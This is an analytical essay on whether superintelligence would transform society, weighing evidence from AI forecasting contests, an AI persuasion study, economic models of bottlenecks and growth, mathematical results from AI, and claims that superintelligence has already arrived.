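Narayanan and Kapoor made their claim testable by predicting that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools.

At that time, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the best AI bots. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the humans did better. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its professionals by mid-2027. In the contest that ran from January to April 2026, the bots scored −1.25 on 99 questions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The difference between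 the teams was no longer statistically significant, although nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs finished second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants made forecasts on topics such as the price of oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and new restrictions on data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimated he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the Hindustan Times points out that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that a four-month contest does not test forecasts several years ahead.

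There is a similar dispute about ForecastBench, a test that compares AI with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that AI had probably caught up. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed record. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound.

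Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters receive the market price along with the question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the results for 527 forecasters as of 11 August and found that none had beaten the market price by more than chance could explain, given the number of comparisons. We would expect this if the market price were already close to the limit of how accurate forecasts can be. However, a forecaster who mostly copied the price would score about the same as the market wherever that limit was.

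Skill can extend how far ahead people can predict events. In a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. So most people are well short of the limit, and the dispute is about whether the best forecasters are close to it.

AI has caught up with the best human teams, but that doesn't show whether chance sets the limit near their level. If it does, AI should stop improving at about that level, and if the limit is higher, it should keep improving. The bots only caught up in 2026, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could still turn out to be right. Even a clear AI victory overall would not quite answer their question, because the contests mix geopolitics with business, health and technology.

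There is some reason to expect AI to become better than people at forecasting. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, attributes AI's advantage to the amount of research it can do. A language model can do in half an hour research that would take the forecaster a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. More research could reduce errors that look irreducible only because nobody has had time to collect the relevant facts.

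Forecasts change society mainly by helping people choose what to do, which requires knowing what each choice would lead to. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year before it was written, AI systems did significantly worse when questions took the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" The experts consulted for the paper thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions. A system could therefore predict recessions very well but be of little help in preventing them.

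### Persuading people

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuasion, but only about persuading people to act against their self-interest. They complained that earlier experiments asked people to change an opinion, which requires no sacrifice, or to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people do willingly.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough comparison so far. Its four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change in a control group who had chatted about something non-political.

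The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for a second attempt, after coaching that showed them what the AI would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
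|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters only with the AI in their own experiment. The researchers calculated the AI's lead over the uncoached debaters in the same way and got 6.0 points. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

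The AI seems to have won by writing more. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion well, and the number of accurate claims less well.

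At the same pace, the AI was no more persuasive than a well-prepared expert, which fits the idea that people are near the limit of how persuasive a short message can be. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that speed is irrelevant in most areas, but here it made a large difference.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the earlier experiments applies here too, because although the money was real, giving a few pence to charity barely goes against a person's own interest.

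*AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that events are already falsifying both of their predictions. Its evidence includes cases linking chatbots to suicides. These are serious evidence that chatbots can contribute to harm, but they don't compare AI with a skilled human manipulator, which is the comparison the prediction was about.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the effect of the human persuaders. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. The researchers add that it is hard to get people to spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot outside a paid survey. To have lasting influence, an AI might have to keep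 talking to the same people and holding their attention.

Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, notes that AI manipulation of elections had not materialised, though many people had thought it imminent. That supports their caution about generalising from experiments to society. But the follow-up predates the 2026 results, and the lack of successful manipulation might mean that few people had seriously tried.

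### Reasoning without new facts

Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that nobody could discover how cells age by reading all the existing research and thinking about it, because much of the necessary data does not exist. On this view, reasoning fills the gaps between known facts but does not produce new ones. It can achieve a lot in mathematics and programming, where the rules are reliable and answers are often easy to check. It achieves less with bodies and economies, whose parts interact in ways that people have to observe.

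A more intelligent researcher could still choose better experiments. Suppose that one of 1,000 chemicals is poisonous and that each test takes a month. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 tests on average, or 42 years. A cleverer researcher could give each chemical its own ten-digit binary number and test ten mixtures. The first would contain every chemical whose first digit is 1, the second every chemical whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each test would reveal one digit of the poisonous chemical's number. The tests can run at the same time, so the researcher would have the answer in a month.

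In this example, intelligence cuts the search from 42 years to one month but cannot shorten it further. Nine yes-or-no tests can distinguish at most 512 possibilities, so no researcher could be sure of finding the poison with fewer than ten, and thinking cannot make the poison act faster. The argument about missing facts is therefore strongest where researchers already choose their experiments well and each experiment is slow, as in trials of anti-ageing drugs. It is weaker where they waste experiments or have not made full use of existing data. AlphaFold, for example, extracted a great deal from protein structures that were already public.

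### Gains that need no greater intelligence

Even if machines never learned more efficiently than people, they could still have large effects. Most simply, a company could copy them, adding artificial workers as fast as it could add computing power. Copying helps most with work that people can divide into parts, and less when chance limits how well anyone can do. In the Metaculus contest, combining forecasts from two to ten bots gave a score of around −2, compared with −4.5 for the top bot alone, but adding more bots made the result worse. The extra bots were weaker forecasters, a problem identical copies would avoid, but copies would share the same mistakes.

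Machines could also pool knowledge that nobody has written down. Making the mirrors for advanced chip factories or refining rare-earth metals depends on many small techniques, which different workers know and may not be able to explain. An AI with recordings and sensor data from every workstation might find these techniques and suggest improvements, helping weaker firms catch up sooner. This is speculative, and each suggestion would need a trial on the factory floor.

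Machines may be able to use patterns that are too complicated for people to understand. Linguists never managed to reduce ordinary conversation to a manageable set of rules, but language models learned to converse from examples. Turbulent air, hot plasmas and economies might contain such patterns, or they might be mostly chaos. The two can look the same until someone finds a pattern. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* therefore casts doubt on whether people can judge how random the world is from what they currently understand.

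Chollet's argument doesn't conflict with the first two of these possibilities. His bound concerns how much one learner can get from a given amount of experience, while copying adds learners and pooling adds experience. Narayanan and Kapoor do disagree with those who expect machines to find patterns in the remaining error, because they think that much of it is chance in many tasks. Who is right will differ from task to task. Nobody will find a pattern in fair coin tosses without more information, but people were far from the limit in predicting protein structure.

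If people were already close to the limit of intelligence in most domains, no system could greatly exceed them there, as Bostrom's definition requires, so superintelligence would be impossible rather than unimpressive. A superintelligence could exist and achieve little only if the results society cares about depended on something other than thinking, such as slow experiments or chance. Even a machine only as good as a person at each task could be copied into a workforce of billions, whose effect on output would depend on the work it could not speed up.

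## Could the economy absorb a superintelligence without a growth explosion?

A superintelligence could solve many important problems and still leave economic output near its previous trend, because somebody has to build, approve, buy and use whatever it invents. The philosopher Max More argued this in 1998 in "Singularity Meets Economy", a reply to Vinge. He thought a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. He expected superintelligence to bring a surge of progress, but no sudden break.

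More accepted that many superintelligences would have a larger effect than one or a few, and that physical change could be fast if advanced robots and nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) already existed. Economists have since modeled his main argument, and much of the dispute about those models concerns robots.

### Weak links

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones suggest that growth may depend less on what people are good at than on what is essential but hard to improve. A hospital with instant, free diagnosis would still need nurses to turn patients over in bed. As diagnosis gets cheaper, nursing becomes a weak link. It makes up more of the hospital's costs, and further improvements in diagnosis matter less.

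One of the three, Charles Jones, applies this idea to AI in the essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Jones (2026) points out that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and electricity, engines, computers and the internet did not change that rate for long. In the slides for a May 2026 talk with the same title, Jones (2026) adds that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing down. AI might also keep growth from slowing down.

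In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a model of weak links. The economy needs a fixed set of tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task is enough for unlimited output, but if σ is below 1, output stays finite as long as any task remains scarce.

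When σ is ½, making half of the work free only doubles output, just as instant coding could at most double the speed of a research team that spends half its time on code. More generally, suppose that tasks earning a share s of national income become free and unlimited. Output is then multiplied by

(1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

The formula comes from how the model adds up tasks. The model raises the quantity of each task to the power (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below 1. An infinite quantity raised to a negative power is zero, so the free tasks drop out and 1 − s of the sum remains. The second exponent converts that remainder back into output.

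| Tasks that become free | Share of income | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Half of all paid labour | 33% | +11% | +19% | +50% | +238% |
| Half of all inputs | 50% | +19% | +35% | +100% | +700% |

These results are close to the published ones. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited free software would raise American output by about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5. For half of all paid labour, which they use to represent cognitive work, they calculate a gain of 18 per cent at a σ of 0.3, compared with almost 19 per cent from the formula. The journal version of Jones's essay gives a gain of 19 per cent from replacing half of all inputs, according to the journal's managing editor on the blog Conversable Economist (2026), which matches a σ of 0.2.

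A gain of 19 per cent spread over ten years would raise annual growth from 2 per cent to about 3.8 per cent, which would be noticeable but far from a Singularity.

But the formula holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, as if the people and equipment no longer needed for the free tasks sat idle. If they all moved into the remaining tasks and did them as well as those already there, output would be multiplied by a further 1/(1 − s). Freeing half of all inputs would then raise output by 138 per cent instead of 19, even with σ at 0.2. Lawyers can't become electricians overnight, so the gain would fall short of 138 per cent for the first few years, but over a decade or two it would exceed 19 per cent.

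The result also depends heavily on σ, which Jones and Tonetti infer from studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. They cite a review that found an average of 0.3 across many such studies, and newer papers that found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Firms in these studies could also automate more tasks, which makes replacement easier, so Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as upper limits on σ and use 0.3 in their model.

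They find further support in computers' share of income. When σ is below 1, an input that becomes much more plentiful should receive a smaller share of income. In American private business, computers' share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, while computing power has grown enormously.

This is good evidence that σ has been below 1. But it comes from a period when computers did narrow jobs and people did the rest, and no country has ever had an unlimited supply of a third of its tasks. Even if σ is between 0.2 and 0.5, making half of all inputs unlimited would raise output by anywhere from 19 to 100 per cent.

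### What Jones and Tonetti project

In Jones and Tonetti's projections, machines take over tasks gradually. Part of each year's output funds research, which produces ideas for better machines. These machines take over more tasks in both research and production, which raises output and funds more research. Workers move into the tasks that machines have not yet taken over.

To set the speed of this loop, they measured past automation in the United States. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If machines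 had taken over no new tasks after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its later productivity growth.

Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and their result depends heavily on it. If the chatbot overestimated the speed of automation by a factor of two, their method guarantees machines a lead over people of only 0.1 points a year, instead of 3.6.

They simulate two futures. In the slow one, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the fast one, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, where automation has been unusually rapid. The figures below come from the March 2026 version.

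| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in annual improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | More than 6% a year by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

In the slow case, it makes almost no difference for the next 75 years whether machines will eventually do every task or leave 3 per cent of them to people for ever. Much later, growth explodes if machines can do every task, but if people have to do even a few, growth falls back to the rate at which people improve, which the model sets at half a per cent a year.

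The slow case is also close to the threshold for an explosion. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback between output, ideas and automation with a single number, and growth explodes when it exceeds 1. The number is 0.95 in the slow case and 2.06 in the fast one. In a rough version of their formula, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 would push the slow case to about 1.3. Even at 2.06, an explosion would not be quick, because the economy needs about 40 years to automate its weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, cites another recent model in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks, but only if automation advances fast enough.

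Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers may change, and some already have. In January, they estimated that machines had improved at least 5 points a year faster than people, but by March they had reduced this to 3. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, reports a delay of 75 years before any explosion. In the slides from May, the slow case barely changes, but the highest growth rate marked on the fast case's chart rises from 9.6 to 13 per cent.

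Neither simulation starts with a superintelligence. The slow case assumes that AI takes over tasks about as gradually as tractors and office computers did, which would be surprisingly slow for a superintelligence. The fast case is a better guide, and at its 2040 growth rate, output would double in less than eight years. But it begins with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, about twice the actual long-run rate, so its economy is already changing faster than the real one.

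### Slow experiments and slow institutions

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepted that intelligence has bottlenecks in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He listed five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and machines take time to do what they do
- missing data
- the complexity of some systems, which makes them hard to predict
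- constraints from people, including laws, habits and reluctance to change
- the laws of physics.

Amodei nevertheless expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, about ten times the current pace. He argued that intelligence can find ways around many of the limits he lists over time, for example by designing laboratory experiments that replace slower tests on animals. His company sells AI, so he has an interest in high expectations, but his list is much the same as the sceptics'. He disagrees with them about how long the limits would hold.

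The economist Tyler Cowen expects the human limits to last longer. He argues that hospitals, universities and government agencies make up a large part of the economy and are slow to reorganise around a new technology. In 2025 he guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual growth. The writer Ruxandra Teslo has made a similar argument about medicine, where she sees clinical trials as the main bottleneck.

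Suppose a new drug takes ten years to reach patients. Scientists spend two years finding the molecule, and trials and regulatory review take the other eight. A superintelligence that found the molecule in an afternoon would cut the wait to eight years. It could also find a hundred molecules at once, but testing them all would require a hundred times as many trial patients. To save more time, it would have to predict which drugs would fail, which depends on data that may not exist, or persuade regulators to accept shorter trials. Regulators have changed such rules quickly before, for vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic.

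Institutions can also be slow for good reasons. Regulators require human trials because drugs that look promising often turn out to be useless or harmful, and drugs designed by a superintelligence would still need testing. The more reliable the superintelligence proved to be, the weaker the case for trials would be, but establishing its reliability would take years of ordinary trials.

Health may also improve without much effect on output. Conversable Economist suggests that several more decades of healthy life could matter more to people than any gain in GDP. If a superintelligence brought this about while the economy grew at 2 per cent a year, it would still have changed society by preventing a great many deaths.

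### If machines take over the weak links

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) praises the Jones and Tonetti model as an account of past growth, but doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects AI to transform the economy. He says that nothing in the model is specific to AI and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago.

In the model, each new idea improves machines at every task in fixed proportions. Real companies would instead aim their research at the bottlenecks, because whoever removed one would earn the most money. If electricians were the last expensive part of building a data centre, every builder of data centres would pay for research into robot electricians. This would speed up automation where it is slow in the model. But research can't remove some bottlenecks, such as a legal requirement that a person sign off each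 installation.

Coey also questions the model's assumption that each doubling of the stock of ideas cuts the number of new ideas from a given research budget to a quarter. AI could soften that decline by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. The model also does not separately represent AI that improves AI, or digital workers, which companies could add by buying computers instead of waiting for the population to grow. Coey does not build a model with these features, and he admits that proposing extensions is much easier than working them out, so his suggestions show where the projections might be too low but not by how much.

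Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, against 13 per cent in the fastest scenario that Jones presents. He thinks σ will stop mattering much once people are no longer the weak links, so the important question is when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person, which he expects around 2030. The bottlenecks would then be things such as energy, whose supply machines can expand.

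Jones and Tonetti name several jobs that they think people will still do for decades, including calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030, AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these jobs economic growth requires. He bases this partly on the rapid increase in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, and claims that this trend will extend to physical work.

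That last step is the weakest part of his case. A program can practise on a computer millions of times and its mistakes do little harm, but a robot that drops a patient can injure them. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. On the other hand, McCluskey is right that the model's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn many different jobs. A superintelligence might also design better robots than people can, although factories would still have to make them.

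The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu set out the general case for explosive growth in a 2023 review. Today, a country can invest in more factories but can't build more workers. If AI could replace workers generally, investment would increase both, and the larger economy could invest still more. Extra artificial researchers would also produce more ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that AI of this kind could plausibly make the economy grow about ten times as fast, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

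A simple calculation shows what would be necessary besides full automation. Suppose that machines did every task, so that output depended only on how much machinery there was. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20 per cent of its output, owns equipment and buildings worth 2.5 years of output, and loses 5 per cent of them to wear each year. With those figures, the stock of machinery would grow by

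0.20/2.5 − 0.05 = 0.03

or 3 per cent a year. For growth of 30 per cent, each pound's worth of machinery would have to produce about 4.4 times as much as it does now. If machinery improved by 10 per cent a year, as in the fast case, this would take about 15 years. Raising investment to half of all output would bring growth to 15 per cent without any better machines, but people would have to consume much less at first.

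Full automation therefore starts a growth explosion only if the machines are cheap and productive, or quickly become so. AI that does mental work may meet this condition well before robots do, because software is cheap to copy.

Some jobs might stay with people because customers want a person to do them. Few parents, for example, would choose a robot teacher for a five-year-old merely because it explained the alphabet better. If most spending shifted to services of this kind, measured output might grow slowly even though machines could make everything else. But a government could still multiply its production of chips, robots and weapons, which doesn't depend on those services, so slow growth would be weak evidence of who held power.

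### What forecasters expect

Predictions of AI's effect on growth differ widely. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and arrived at 0.7 points. The table shows how much larger output would be after ten years at various growth rates than after ten years at the ordinary 2 per cent. The last two rows use rates that the forecasters expect around 2040.

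| Forecast | Annual growth | Output after ten years, compared with 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 points extra | Less than 1% larger |
| Cowen | About 0.5 points extra | 5% larger |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points extra | 7% larger |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | 9.6% | Twice as large |
| McCluskey, on Bayesian Investor | At least 30% | At least 11 times as large |

The first three forecasts are about AI as the forecasters expected it to develop, and only the last assumes general-purpose robots, so they can't all be read as predictions about superintelligence. Someone who accepted Acemoglu's estimate for the next ten years could still expect a superintelligence to transform the economy later.

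AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* applies nine sets of estimates, from banks, economists and AI researchers, to American output between 2026 and 2035. A quadrillion dollars is about thirty times current annual American output. In the most sceptical forecasts, the world is barely different from today's.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' predictions differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy once it existed, rather than how soon it would arrive. Faster AI progress would therefore not settle the argument by itself. Evidence about the weak links would help more, such as whether firms that automate most of a job go on to automate the rest, or whether the last few tasks hold them up for decades.

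### Slow gains and sudden harm

Jones argues that weak links, which slow down the benefits of AI, may speed up the harm. When every task is essential, damage to one can hurt the whole economy. Somebody with an AI that was superhuman at software engineering might break into the financial system or a virology laboratory without having to wait for companies to reorganise or regulators to approve anything.

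Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American income. The table uses the model of weak links to compare the effect of making software free and unlimited with the effect of losing half or nine-tenths of it.

| σ | Unlimited software | Half of software lost | Nine-tenths of software lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5% | −6% | −73% |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | −3% | −51% |
| 0.5 | +2% | −2% | −15% |

The lower σ is, the less an abundance of software helps and the more a severe shortage hurts. If a low σ is a reason to expect little from superintelligence, it is also a reason to fear the damage superintelligence could do. How long the losses lasted would depend on how quickly the damage could be repaired. A bank with clean backups might reopen within days, while a power company that had to order new transformers could wait more than a year.

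## Has a superintelligence already arrived without a Singularity?

In 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith and the investor Clifford Sosin claimed that superintelligence is already here and that the world is much the same. Economists usually assume in their forecasts that it is still to come. Sosin suggests talking for an hour to Fable 5, one of Anthropic's AI models, then talking to your ten smartest friends, and asking yourself who was smarter. He expects you to choose the model, but he calls its effect so far "somehow, incremental".

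If both men are right, a superintelligence already exists and there has been no Singularity. But Sosin's test is narrow. An hour's conversation tests for wide knowledge and quick, fluent answers. It shows little about whether a system could manage a company for a year or carry out a long research project without help.

### What Smith means by superintelligence

Smith gave his reasons in an earlier essay, which Asia Times republished. Computers far surpassed people in memory and calculation long before modern AI. In the 1970s, mathematicians used one to prove that four colours are enough for any map, by checking more cases than a person could. But computers still lacked language, pattern recognition and the ability to reason with concepts. Smith thinks that language models now have these at roughly human level, and that combining them with a computer's speed and memory produces something superhuman.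 Such a system can read an entire scientific literature in minutes and be an expert in every subject at once.

Smith accepts that AI's abilities are "jagged": it is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. But human abilities are jagged too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people, and Smith's pet rabbit can distinguish sounds that he can't. People took over the planet anyway, so he argues that AI could do the same without being best at everything.

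This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI can't be dangerous until it beats people at every task. But today's systems still aren't superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, which requires them to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains. Smith suspects AI may never be much better than a thoughtful person at recommending a film or choosing where to have lunch. The system he describes is closer to Vinge's "weak superhumanity", a mind of roughly human quality that runs very fast. It is even further from meeting the DeepMind test, which requires it to outperform tens of thousands of experts.

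A looser definition would make the question too easy to answer. If a few superhuman abilities were enough, a pocket calculator would be a small step towards superintelligence, and the computers of the 1970s might already have qualified as superintelligent.

Smith also bets, though he admits he might be wrong, that today's AI could take control of the Earth if it had three more things: permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and automation of everything needed to produce AI. Each of these would be a major advance, so his bet is more about a possible future system than the present one. In February, Smith (2026) went further in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, writing that humanity's destiny is now mostly outside its control. If he is right, daily life could look normal while the balance of power is already changing.

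### The evidence from mathematics

The best evidence for Smith's claim comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős left about 1,179 conjectures, of which roughly 41 per cent have solutions. According to a web page started by the mathematician Terence Tao, AI tools helped move about 100 of them into the "solved" column between October 2025 and early 2026. The tools mostly found solutions that people had already published, but in at least two cases a language model produced an original proof with little human input.

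Tao explained that AI can try a thousand problems and solve the dozen easiest, which no human mathematician would bother to do. A system that solves 12 problems in 1,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of solving one chosen at random. Such a system is very useful when any new result is welcome, but much less so to someone who needs a cure for a particular disease.

AI models solved harder problems later in the year. In May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each solving or making substantial progress on a long-standing problem. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding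 all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at the prices it charged for an existing model. The average of about $200 per solution is less than many professionals charge for a day's work.

According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), the results cover fields from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography, and Anthropic and Google have also reported advances. Smith adds that an AI model disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, an 87-year-old algebra problem, and that Tao used AI to help him understand the solution.

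Few mathematicians, if any, have made progress on old problems in so many fields. But OpenAI selected the ten results, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the model fails. People also worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts. Tao expects this cooperation to continue. In an interview quoted by Willison (2026), he describes a "big mathematics" in which people keep the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work.

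Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because its answers are often easy to check. Superhuman ability in mathematics would not show that a system was superhuman at medicine or diplomacy.

### Research that still needs people

OpenAI's claims about AI research are more modest. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

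So far, people decide what the agents work on. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes human researchers choosing what needs doing and several agents each taking on a limited part of it. OpenAI's figures measure how much work the company gives to its agents, and eWeek warns against reading them as a count of the researchers it could replace.

A company might keep people in charge of its agents for safety, so human direction doesn't prove that the agents couldn't direct themselves. But OpenAI treats a more independent researcher as a goal for 2028, and a system that greatly exceeded human researchers should already be able to choose good questions on its own.

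A biology project shows how hard it can be to tell what intelligence contributes. Researchers connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the company Ginkgo. The model proposed experiments, the laboratory ran them, and the model used the results to choose the next ones. This cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent. Smith quotes the commentator Ole Lehmann, who says a human researcher might test 20 to 30 combinations in a good month, whereas the system tested 6,000 in each round.

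By that comparison, one round included as many tests as a person could do in 17 to 25 years. But a robot laboratory would be fast whoever chose the experiments. To measure the value of GPT-5's choices, researchers would have to run the same laboratory with an ordinary statistical program choosing the experiments and compare the costs. The 40 per cent saving is valuable, but it is much smaller than the increase in the number of tests.

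### Companies as superintelligences

The software engineer and novelist Ramez Naam made a similar claim in 2010, without relying on AI. Vinding quotes him at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Naam argued that large organisations, whose staff share knowledge and use powerful software, are already superhuman intelligences that can do things no individual can.

His main example was the chipmaker Intel, which improves itself. Its engineers use computers to design faster chips, which make the computers better at designing the next ones. Yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger. Google's percentage growth in revenue, staff and servers slowed too. Naam concluded that self-improvement does not always lead to runaway growth, because other forces tend to slow it down.

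Intel is certainly better than any one person at designing chips, but it is more doubtful that Intel is a superintelligence. Being a large group of experts isn't enough to pass the DeepMind test. A company also depends on individual people for most of its ideas. Ten thousand employees can check far more designs than one employee can, but they may be no better at thinking of a new principle.

Naam's example is weaker evidence about AI because Intel can't copy its best engineer the way an AI company could copy an artificial one. Intel has to recruit people, train them and pay managers to coordinate them, and all of this gets harder as the company grows.

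Vinding thinks that even a million times as many programmers would soon run short of hardware and energy. The whole economy has to supply these, so he thinks the real question is whether the economy can grow explosively. The novelist William Hertling was more optimistic about a Singularity in his reply to two of Naam's later posts. But in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several quantities that nobody knows precisely.

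### Has the world stayed the same?

Smith's evidence for an unchanged world is mostly about work. People still travel to their jobs, sit in front of computers and collect their pay. They are staying in their jobs longer, and he sees no significant disruption to employment. Productivity growth has been fairly strong but not remarkable. Long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than it did ten years ago, although many people expected AI to replace truck drivers before mathematicians.

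These facts rule out a sudden, general collapse of employment. They don't show that AI has had no effect on society, because they compare the present with the past rather than with a present without AI. Employment could have stayed level because AI had no effect on it, or because AI destroyed some jobs while data centre construction created others.

National averages can also hide large effects on small groups. Suppose that recent graduates in the jobs most exposed to AI make up 2 per cent of workers, and that a fifth of them lose their jobs or never find one. Total employment would fall by only 0.4 per cent, or less if some of them found other work, and an economist who looked only at the total could easily miss it. It is better to compare young people in exposed jobs with people of the same age in other jobs, before and after AI tools became common. Even this could mislead if high interest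 rates or a fall in demand hit the exposed industries at the same time.

Productivity figures have a similar problem. Suppose AI doubles the speed of work that accounts for a tenth of all working hours. The economy could then produce the same output in 5 per cent fewer hours, so output per hour would rise by about 5.3 per cent. The table shows how much this would add to annual productivity growth if the change took five years.

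| Share of the affected workers who use AI well | Total gain in output per hour | Extra growth a year for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3% | 0.25 points |
| 50% | 2.6% | 0.5 points |
| 100% | 5.3% | 1.0 points |

An extra quarter of a point is too small to identify in one or two years of national statistics. A full point would be easier to see, but economists would still have to separate it from the effects of recessions, investment and shifts between industries. AI could therefore have already changed some people's work a great deal even if the figures show "nothing amazing".

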